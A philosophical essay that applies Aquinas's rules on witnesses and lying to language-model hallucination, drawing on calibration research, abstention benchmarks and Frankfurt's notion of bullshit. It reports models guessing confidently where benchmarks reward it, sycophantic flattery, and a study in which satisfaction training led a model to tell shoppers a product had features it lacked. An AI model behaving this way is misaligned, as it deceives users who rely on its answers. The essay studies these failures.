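In New Advent's *Question 70. Injustice with regard to the person of the witness*, Aquinas asks whether false testimony is always a mortal sin. An objector argues that it isn't, because a witness may be ignorant of the facts, and such ignorance excuses him. Aquinas replies that a witness should state as certain only what he is certain of, and express doubt about the rest. But because human memory is frail, he may feel certain of something false. If he has thought it over "with due care" and still feels certain, he doesn't sin mortally by asserting it, because the falsehood is accidental rather than intended.

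The rule requires a witness to match his words to his confidence and to take due care in forming it. Suppose a man saw a car at dusk and thinks it was probably red. If he testifies that he is certain, he overstates his confidence. If he feels certain only because he never considered the poor light, his words match his confidence, but he has not taken due care.

Only the careless witness is a clear case of rashness. The one who claims a certainty he knows he lacks is, by Aquinas's definition, lying about how sure he is, even though he thinks the car was red. If he just says "It was red", whether he lies depends on whether an unqualified statement under oath indirectly asserts that he is sure.

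In the same reply, Aquinas excuses the ignorance of a witness who has taken due care, which implies that carelessness matters. It also matters in his treatment of killing by chance, but it doesn't turn a witness into a liar. Aquinas names three wrongs in false testimony: the broken oath, the injustice to another person and the falsehood itself. A witness whose carelessness leads to an innocent man's conviction has plausibly done him an injustice without lying.

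Due care doesn't require proof. In article 2 of the same question, Aquinas says that nobody can have demonstrative certainty about human affairs, so a court must be content with probable certainty, which is right in most cases and wrong in a few. He also says that testimony is no weaker when one witness gives a time or place and another says he doesn't remember it.

Aquinas is stricter about oaths. The purpose of an oath is to confirm a statement, and a false statement defeats that purpose, so he makes falsehood essential to perjury. He therefore holds that a man who swears to a falsehood in good faith commits perjury to some degree, though less than one who swears to a truth he thinks false. Aquinas also counts swearing without judgment as a kind of perjury, because it risks falsehood. However, he excuses someone who swears by a slip of the tongue without noticing that he is swearing, since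 such a person seems not to intend to swear.

### Calibration and the witness rule

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker or model is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Aquinas's probable certainty resembles high confidence short of 100 per cent, since he allows that statements made with it will occasionally be false.

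A calibrated speaker may still be careless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky, and over the years she would be perfectly calibrated. But a careful witness whose memory has begun to fail may be badly calibrated through no fault of his own.

A language model can compute well-calibrated probabilities and still print an answer that sounds too certain. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those measurements concern the probabilities the model computes, which a user doesn't see. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is perfectly calibrated, because each date has one chance in 365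 of being right. But when the system draws one date at random and prints "3 July", the user sees no sign of doubt. A person who knew the odds and testified to 3 July as certain would break Aquinas's rule. Kalai and colleagues remark that it would be unnatural to print "I'm 1/365 certain". People ordinarily express that much doubt by saying "I don't know".

### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in pretrained models by comparing the task of producing sentences with the easier task of judging them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if its probabilities serve as verdicts, so that a statement passes when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

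error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can classify them well and seldom gets them wrong. But no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. If the birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates, and nearly every date it generates for that person should be an error.

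To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. Turing's method estimates that the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species she hasn't yet seen. In the same way, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. The full bound subtracts some small corrections:

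error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the corrections come to about one percentage point. A well-calibrated model would therefore be wrong at least 19 per cent of the time.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove the problem. Obituaries normally give a date of birth, and a model fitted to the training text will tend to give dates about as often as the text does. The model can imitate these confident statements without having the facts.

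This explanation fits Case B, but it fits the fabricated references of Case C less well, because authors and libraries usually mention a publication many times. The 2026 paper suggests that models may fabricate references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

A finished system need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could train a model to decline to answer more often, but most of the tests they use give it no credit for declining.

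### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. So a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way.

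A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If an answer has probability p of being right and an error costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than the zero for silence only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the average is 4p − 3, so answering pays only above 75 per cent confidence. (The 2025 paper pairs 75 per cent with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

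| Penalty per error | Answering pays above | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 per cent and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so o4-mini's apparent advantage in accuracy had come from guessing rather than greater knowledge.

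They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as some school examinations do, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. In February 2026 they tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

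The researchers also tested a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Aquinas similarly advises judges to reject a single witness who contradicts himself about what he saw. On ordinary questions with no stated scoring rule, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it. But with one point off for each error, it raised the model's score from 5 to 28 per 100 questions.

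Most benchmarks give a model that declines to answer the same score as one that answers wrongly, so they reward guessing, which Aquinas forbids a witness to do. On his account, a witness who says he doesn't remember does not weaken the case.

### How often leading models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, so it measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88 per cent on an older set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that developers can greatly reduce confident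 guessing.

Not every new model guesses less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, raising its rate by 14 points to 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 was a poor judge of when to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had set a record for accuracy, at 67.2 per cent, but had answered 72.6 per cent of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining to answer, which is about 24 per cent of all questions. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would have scored about −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than the zero it would have got for answering nothing.

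The witness rule covers both declining to answer and expressing doubt when answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measured the two separately, as restraint and calibration, in 14 models in August 2026. They used 3,000 questions that the models should have been unable or unlikely to answer, about invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a value blacked out in a document. Restraint is the share of questions on which a model declined or hedged. To measure calibration, they asked the model how confident it was in each answer it gave without a hedge, and compared this with how often it was right. A calibration score of 1 means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

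| Model | Restraint | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 0.26 |

Claude 3 Haiku usually held back from answering, but when it did answer, its stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini seldom held back and was better calibrated than most. Across all 14 models, Şenol and colleagues found no reliable link between restraint and calibration, although the sample is too small to rule one out. Nearly all the models found the blacked-out values once the researchers restored them, so inability to read the documents doesn't explain the differences. However, the study excluded models that reason before answering, including the strongest ones, and its automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models compared with human coders' judgements.

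### Whether a model can be rash

Given these results, some models could naturally be called rash, but Augustine considers rashness a fault and describes the rash person as believing what he *ought* not to believe. Aquinas doesn't blame a man for scratching his beard without thinking, or for swearing an oath without noticing it. A Thomist who thinks a model can't deliberate or notice anything will conclude that it can't be rash either, just as a bathroom scale isn't rash if it shows a weight to three decimal places but is wrong by a kilogram.

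A functionalist can point to evidence that a model has something it could use to be careful. Cheang and colleagues' detectors could usually distinguish Case B errors from correct answers using the model's internal activity. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often when the penalty for errors was higher. A system that has an internal sign of its ignorance and can adjust to the penalty for error, but answers anyway, behaves much as a rash person does, whereas the scale has no comparable way to hold back.

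This makes "rash" a fair description of how such a model behaves, but blame requires more. A rash witness can recognise that he owed the court more care, and the court can hold him to account. If a model answers less often when told about a penalty, that doesn't show that it recognises a duty.

Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always being in "test-taking" mode, and their explanation also suggests that the fault may lie with developers. A student who guesses in an examination with no penalty for errors isn't rash, because everyone understands that a guess there isn't testimony. But if developers select a model for its examination scores and then offer its answers to people who want reliable information, those people receive guesses without knowing it. The developers can foresee this, so they have a duty of care that doesn't depend on what the model is.

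It may be hard to assign responsibility to any one party. SimpleQA wasn't intended to have accuracy as its headline measure, but others often use it that way. A developer who ignores that measure may lose customers to one who doesn't. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, although together they produce models that guess too much. A developer who knows that a model often guesses can say so, or can train it to decline more often.

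### A lawyer who files an invented case

Case C adds a human speaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites an incident in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained hallucinated cases. The lawyers believed the cases were correct. Their mistake involves three separate matters: the model's output, the lawyers' belief and the care they took.

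The output is materially false, but the lawyers' honesty doesn't depend on what produced it. Their honesty would have been the same if they had taken the citation from a misprinted textbook.

When the lawyers submitted the research, they believed the cases existed and meant to tell the truth, so in Aquinas's terms their statement was materially false but formally true. It wasn't a lie, even though a court penalised them for it.

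Their belief doesn't show that they took due care. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and if he submits it without doing so, he treats something he has merely read on a screen as something he knows. He isn't a witness, but he is telling a court what the law is, and another person's case may depend on it. Aquinas's condition for excusing a false statement, that the speaker has first considered the matter with due care, seems to apply to him at least as strongly. The same citation can come from lawyers who differ in all these respects:

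| The lawyer's belief and conduct | Is the citation false? | Does he lie, for Aquinas? | Is he careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks the case is real and doesn't look it up. | Yes | No | Yes |
| He thinks it is real because he found it in a trusted database, which someone had altered. | Yes | No | No |
| He has looked it up, knows that it is invented and cites it anyway. | Yes | Yes | No |
| He thinks it is real and doesn't look it up, and it does exist. | No | No | Yes |

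Due care also depends on what people in the lawyer's position can be expected to know. A lawyer who had never heard that a chatbot could invent a case might plead ignorance with some plausibility. That plea is much weaker after widely reported sanctions such as those in Delaware and Massachusetts, because a lawyer who still doesn't know of the danger has probably neglected to find out.

He might reply that he checked by asking the model again. Asking again can expose a guess if the answers differ, as they did with the three birthdays for Adam Kalai. But a model with a strong false association may repeat the same error every time. Aquinas normally requires at least two witnesses, and a witness who repeats his testimony still counts as one. A law report or a court's own records would be an independent source.

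Another lawyer may have no belief about whether the case exists. He sees that the citation supports his argument and files it without wondering whether it is real. He can't claim honest error, because he doesn't think the citation is true, but he isn't lying about the case either, because he doesn't think the citation is false.

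## Indifference to truth

Several philosophers think a language model produces text without regard for whether it is true, like a lawyer who files a citation without wondering whether the case exists. The lawyer wants a brief that looks well supported, and the citation serves that purpose whether or not the case is real. On these philosophers' view, a model that gives a wrong birthplace has neither made an honest mistake nor lied, because it wasn't trying to get the answer right or wrong.

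### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term for speech of this kind. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) retells an anecdote by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. In a nursing home after having her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Taking the story at face value for the sake of argument, Frankfurt says that Pascal wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and that she hadn't made a careless mistake, because she wasn't trying to be accurate. Her remark wasn't based on a belief that it was true or a belief that it was false, and Frankfurt regards this indifference to how things are as the essence of bullshit.

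A liar has to keep track of the truth. To lie about how much money is in his pocket, a man must think he knows the amount and then state a different one. Frankfurt compares the liar and the honest speaker to players on opposite sides of the same game, since both respond to the facts as they understand them. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, while the rare person whom Augustine calls a real liar, who loves deception for its own sake, treats it as a reason to make it. The bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because someone who indulges in it may lose the habit of attending to the facts.

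Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is still fake because of how it was made. The bullshitter misrepresents his purpose. A Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers doesn't care what his audience believes about them. He wants people to think he is a patriot, and he hides that he has no central interest in whether his words are true.

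The orator is both indifferent to truth and deceptive about his purpose. Pascal seems only indifferent, since she was hardly trying to fool Wittgenstein about what she was doing. This difference became important when philosophers applied Frankfurt's idea to machines.

### The case that ChatGPT produces bullshit

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In their terms, a speaker who is indifferent to truth produces hard bullshit if he intends to mislead his audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he does not.

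"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing. Likely sentences are often true, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but so will a skilful human bullshitter.

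Their argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. They hold that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that it acquired this function through a process much like artificial selection. Some philosophers think such a process can give a thing purposes that resemble intentions. If these philosophers are right, ChatGPT aims to pass for a being with beliefs and an agenda, and so to mislead people about what it is doing. Hicks and his colleagues accept that this depends on controversial views about the mind. They are more confident in applying the term to a student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT, because the student wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it.

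They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, but the same process produces its true and false sentences.

Noreen Herzfeld, whose sources include Augustine's *De mendacio*, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. She argued that AI systems lack both the intention and the motive to lie. They have no emotions, no body and none of the social awareness people use to understand other minds, so they have no internal basis for judging whether a sentence is true. In Augustine's terms, such a system can't have a double heart, because it doesn't believe one thing while saying another. Herzfeld concluded that its output is merely bullshit, and that people deceived by a computer should look for the hidden agent who benefits.

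### Replies to the charge

Herzfeld's claim that AI systems have nothing by which to judge a sentence can be challenged. In the experiments on lying under instruction and under pressure, models had correct information that they used in one task and contradicted in another. This shows that the models contain something with which an output can agree or conflict, though it doesn't show that they care about truth.

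Hicks and his colleagues describe at length how a model learns to predict words but say little about post-training. A blog post, *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, replies that human feedback also trains a model to give answers that people judge factual. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* goes further and calls generative AI "accuracy-driven". That is too strong as a general description, because raters can reward only what looks accurate to them.

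Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge of indifference to truth fails even on its own terms, and draws on several philosophical accounts of what a function is. In one of them, Larry Wright defines a thing's function as roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts. By this test, a model's functions depend on why its developers kept it as it is. If they chose one version over another because it answered more questions correctly, answering correctly is one of its functions, along with sounding human.

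Hicks and his colleagues discuss a related reply, that developers can connect a model to a database. They answer that the model will use the data only to make its text more convincing. But if someone asks when a train leaves and can check the answer, a convincing answer has to match the timetable, so aiming to convince and aiming to be right lead to the same output.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, agrees that models bullshit, on the ground that "There's nothing there to do the caring." Landes also distinguishes bullshit from lies by what a listener can infer from them. Suppose a friend likes people to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he says three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, the listener can infer nothing about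 his sleep.

This test separates the hallucination in Case A from the one in Case B. A model outputs "Chicago" because of what it has learned about Obama, so a reader who knew how models err could infer that Obama has a strong connection with the city. The same reader could infer nothing about Brenda Johnston from the answer "Portland". The charge of bullshit therefore fits Case B much better than Case A.

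### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference by comparing what a model tells a user with what it seems to believe. They put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, p. Its claim, y, is 1 if its reply to the user presents the statement as true and 0 if the reply presents it as false. The formula is:

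Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. If a model's claims follow its beliefs, r is close to 1. If its claims systematically reverse its beliefs, as a consistent liar's would, r is close to −1. In both cases the index is near 0. When the claims don't depend on the beliefs, r is close to 0 and the index is near 1. A model that is honestly mistaken has a low index, because it outputs what it believes.

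Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards responses people rate highly. In a simulated shop, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The model could see a table of product features, but the user couldn't. The table listed the feature as present or absent in the cheapest product, or gave no information about it. The researchers ran 3,600 such scenarios before and after training models for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8B show how often the model told the user that the product had the feature.

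| What the table said about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. More than 80 per cent of its responses now received the top satisfaction rating.

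They also used another language model to look for four kinds of misleading talk: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. In the shop, all four became more common after training, and the estimated harm that paltering did to users' choices nearly doubled. These counts are less reliable than the figures in the table, because human judges labelling the same kinds of talk agreed only slightly more than chance.

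The experiment shows how rewarding satisfaction affected two small and fairly old models, but not that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. Before this training, Llama-3-8B's claims matched the table fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting words is enough to make a model a bullshitter.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios where the model always had unfavourable information about a product. In these scenarios, the model's beliefs may vary too little for a correlation to appear. The printed figures also conflict with the formula, since the paper gives a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would make the index 0.52. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, but if −0.48 is correct, it would suggest that the model tends to claim the opposite of what it believes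 rather than being indifferent to its beliefs.

Even a correct index describes a pattern over many claims, whereas Aquinas judges single acts. When the table listed a feature as absent and the trained model claimed to the user that it was present, the claim conflicted with the model's information, as in the MASK cases. When the table gave no information about the feature, there was nothing for the claim to contradict. Both kinds of claim raise the index, but only the first resembles speaking contra mentem.

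### Aquinas on a speaker with no belief

Every speaker Aquinas compares in article 1 of *Lying* believes his words either true or false. Aquinas doesn't discuss the indifferent speaker, or bluffer, who believes neither. By the test of formal falsity, the bluffer seems not to be lying. He may well foresee that his words could be false, but he doesn't believe they are false or choose them for their falsity, so any falsity is outside his intention.

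In article 3, however, Aquinas condemns lying because the liar signifies in words "what he does not have in his mind", and that seems to cover the bluffer too. A statement signifies a judgement, and a bluffer who says that an engine runs well hasn't judged that it does. He has the sentence in mind only in the sense that he understands it.

These two articles suggest different definitions of a lie, the first of which is Brower's:

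- Contrary belief: S lies if and only if S asserts p and believes that p is false.
- Missing belief: S lies if and only if S asserts p and does not believe that p is true.

Anyone who believes that p is false normally doesn't believe that it is true, so a lie on the contrary-belief definition is also a lie on the missing-belief definition. The two definitions differ over people who have no belief either way.

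Suppose a student answers an exam question about a novel she hasn't read. She writes that the river scenes express the heroine's loneliness, although she has no idea whether the novel has any. She has still made a statement, since making a statement doesn't entail believing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Now suppose two salesmen tell customers that a car's engine runs perfectly. One knows that it misfires, and the other has never checked.

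| Speaker | A lie by contrary belief? | A lie by missing belief? |
|---|---|---|
| The student who hasn't read the novel | No | Yes |
| The salesman who knows that the engine misfires | Yes | Yes |
| The salesman who has never looked at the engine | No | Yes |
| A model that outputs "Portland" in Case B | No | Only if the model asserts it |

The missing-belief definition explains why a customer might feel that either salesman lied to him, since he relied on both to tell him what they thought. But it may count too many statements as lies. If a woman thinks the library is probably on Mill Street and tells a stranger that it is there, she is lying under this definition unless thinking something is probably true counts as believing it.

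The student may be lying about something else. If she writes "When I reread the last chapter", she says something about herself that she knows is false, which is a lie on both definitions. Without such a sentence, it is less clear whether she has lied about herself. Brower thinks a speaker can assert something indirectly. If the student, by writing her confident sentence, indirectly asserts that she believes it, she has lied about her own mind even on the contrary-belief definition. Frankfurt suggests a reason to doubt this. A man who says "I have twenty dollars in my pocket" gives people good grounds to suppose he believes it, but his sentence contains and implies no statement about his beliefs. If that is right, the student misrepresents her mind without lying about it.

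The two articles can be reconciled without changing the definition in article 1. In article 3, Aquinas asks why lying is wrong, and his reason can apply to more than lies, just as driving drunk and driving half asleep are both wrong because they endanger other people. Austriaco quotes another passage in which Aquinas says that whoever speaks what is not in the heart speaks as he should not, and that this happens in every lie. Aquinas doesn't say that it happens only in lies. The bluffer can therefore be at fault for the same reason as a liar, even though he doesn't lie.

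The contrary-belief definition is the better reading of Aquinas's account of a lie. A defender of the missing-belief definition could reply that acts take their kind from their object, so if the bluffer and the liar both signify what they don't have in mind, their acts are of the same kind. But in article 1 Aquinas says specifically that the liar's will is directed at stating what is false. Article 3 shows that he would still have grounds to condemn the bluffer under this definition.

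Later Thomists mostly use phrases that fit this reading. Tollefsen (2014) defends the view that an assertion contrary to the speaker's mind is always wrong, whatever the speaker's intentions. The *Catholic Encyclopedia*'s phrase, "at variance with the mind", is looser but also suggests a conflict. Clem's *Post-Truth and Vices Opposed to Truth* (2018) uses Aquinas's virtue of truth to analyse Frankfurt's idea. Clem is mainly concerned with a culture that accepts and even expects disregard for truth, a condition he calls "truth indifference" and regards as structural sin. He develops the account in "A Thomistic Theory of Bullshit", a chapter of *Lying and Truthfulness* (2023).

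### What the two definitions imply for a model

On the contrary-belief definition, neither "Portland" nor "Chicago" is a lie, because neither contradicts anything the model believes.

Under the missing-belief definition, models can lie only if they assert things. If they do, and a learned association counts as a belief, "Portland" is a lie and "Chicago" is an honest error. The correctly guessed birthday in Case D would also be a lie, because the model had not learned the date.

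If models make assertions but can't believe anything, the definition has the stranger result that every correct answer they give is a lie, even "Obama was born in Honolulu." It is more plausible that something incapable of belief doesn't assert in the relevant sense, or that a missing belief isn't enough for a lie.

### Whether something that cannot care can be indifferent

A similar difficulty affects the word "indifferent". In his question on falsity, in the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas distinguishes a privation from a negation. Blindness is a privation, because only something whose nature is to see can be blind. A stone's lack of sight is only a negation. A Thomist can likewise say that a lawyer who doesn't care whether a case exists lacks a concern he ought to have, whereas a model simply has no concerns.

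Hicks and his colleagues recognise that a rock can't care about truth and yet isn't a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to perform speech acts. But an automatic sign at a railway station also produces sentences without caring about truth, and nobody would call its announcement of a delay bullshit if the sign draws on accurate data. Not caring about truth therefore isn't enough to make a machine's output bullshit, even when the output consists of sentences.

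*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by defining bullshit in terms of a process instead of an attitude. A process produces bullshit if it generates assertions and rewards them for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate. This allows for what the paper calls "bullshit without bullshitter". The railway sign doesn't fit the definition, but a model trained only to satisfy users does. A model trained to answer correctly, and to decline when it can't, fits it much less well.

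A model can be more or less indifferent to truth in this functional sense, and researchers can try to measure how indifferent it is. Calling it indifferent doesn't blame it, because the description doesn't imply that the model has a will that should have been directed at the truth. Developers do have such a will, so if they train a model to please its users without asking whether its answers are true, they are indifferent in the same sense as the lawyer.

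## The intention to deceive and the fact of being deceived

People believe false answers from language models and act on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes the case in a review of how people respond to such errors. A company can be responsible for a customer's false belief even if nobody there intended him to have it, whereas effective falsity requires that intention.

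### How readily people accept false answers

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems that tempt them to answer too quickly. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden prompts made it give the right answer to some problems and a wrong answer to others.

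In the first study, people working alone solved about 46 per cent of the problems, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The figure rose to 71 per cent when the assistant was right and fell to about 31 per cent when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that the study had 359 participants, and that those who opened the chat followed 92.7 per cent of the assistant's correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it was wrong, which suggests that many believed its answers and were not just copying them to save effort.

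The way an answer is written also affects whether people believe it. In a controlled experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that adding an explanation made participants rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. When nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true in an MIT Media Lab experiment, a chatbot's deceptive reasoning could persuade them more than accurate reasoning did.

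Warnings help less than one might expect. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better. Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, and few studies have examined real customers using a company's chatbot.

Shaw and Nave arranged for the assistant in their experiment to give false answers. If anyone intended the participants to accept those answers, it was the researchers. But a participant who wrote "10 cents" would have been just as deceived if the assistant had hallucinated the answer. The participant's false belief is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the belief alone whether anyone intended it.

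Deceiving a reader doesn't create Aquinas's other two falsities either. "Obama was born in Chicago" is false even if nobody reads it, and a reader doesn't will anything false by believing it.

### Whether confident prose is deceptive by its kind

In article 3 of *Lying*, Aquinas treats a joking lie as a deceptive kind of statement, even though the speaker does not intend to deceive. For example, a man might tell his friends, with a broad grin, that he once wrestled a crocodile. People who say such things usually mean to be believed, but he wants to amuse his friends, and his grin shows that he is joking.

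A hallucination also lacks an intention to deceive, and it takes the form of a statement people would normally believe. Unlike the grin, however, its manner encourages belief. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw's description of AI as something that "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". The wording gives the reader no sign that "Chicago" is less reliable than a correct answer.

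The comparison is weak in one respect, because Aquinas is classifying human acts and a model's output may not be an act. His account of tin as false gold avoids this problem, since a thing can be false in that sense if its appearance usually leads people to a false opinion. Confident wording rarely misleads readers when a model names capital cities, which it nearly always gets right, but equally confident wording will mislead them almost every time when the model guesses strangers' birthdays.

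Readers may also get a false impression of the model itself. The philosopher John Danaher calls this superficial state deception. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* explains that it occurs when a robot's signal suggests that the robot has some capacity or internal state. Danaher contrasts it with deception about the outside world, such as a false report of an earthquake. When a model states a birthday without hedging, the statement suggests that the model has learned the date. In Case D, the reader therefore gains a true belief about the birthday but a false one about how the model arrived at it.

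Researchers disagree about whether such signals are deceptive. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, some think they are not, as long as the robot's design gives people the right expectations of what it can do. Aquinas makes a similar point about figures of speech, which he says are not lies because they state what their hearers should understand by them. If readers took every birthday given without a hedge as a guess, the wording would mislead nobody. But general warnings have only a weak effect, which suggests that a short disclaimer doesn't make people read answers this way.

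Confident machine prose can therefore tend to deceive when the confidence is unwarranted. This tendency isn't effective falsity, which requires an intention to deceive. The joking lie shows that a false statement can have the tendency without the intention.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Someone could reply that models sound convincing because developers trained them to. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. *The Polite Liar* helps explain why, arguing that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, often even when the confident answer is slightly wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes models less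 truthful. It adds that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training for user satisfaction made a model much more likely to claim that a product had a feature it lacked.

Aquinas adopts Augustine's list of eight kinds of lie, the fifth of which people tell out of an excessive desire to please. But even a lie told to please someone has to come from a will to say something false. If training has made a model more likely to produce pleasing falsehoods, that still leaves open who, if anyone, intends to deceive the reader.

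The people who rate a language model's answers are unlikely to intend deception. A rater who prefers a confident wrong answer has probably believed it, so she has been deceived too.

The developers want people to find the model's answers convincing, but it doesn't follow that they want anyone to believe something false. One test is how they would react if users stopped believing the false answers and went on believing the true ones. A developer who wants well-informed customers would be delighted, but one who wants people to buy phones that lack a feature they asked for would be disappointed, because his plan depends on their false belief. He intends to deceive them and uses the model to do it.

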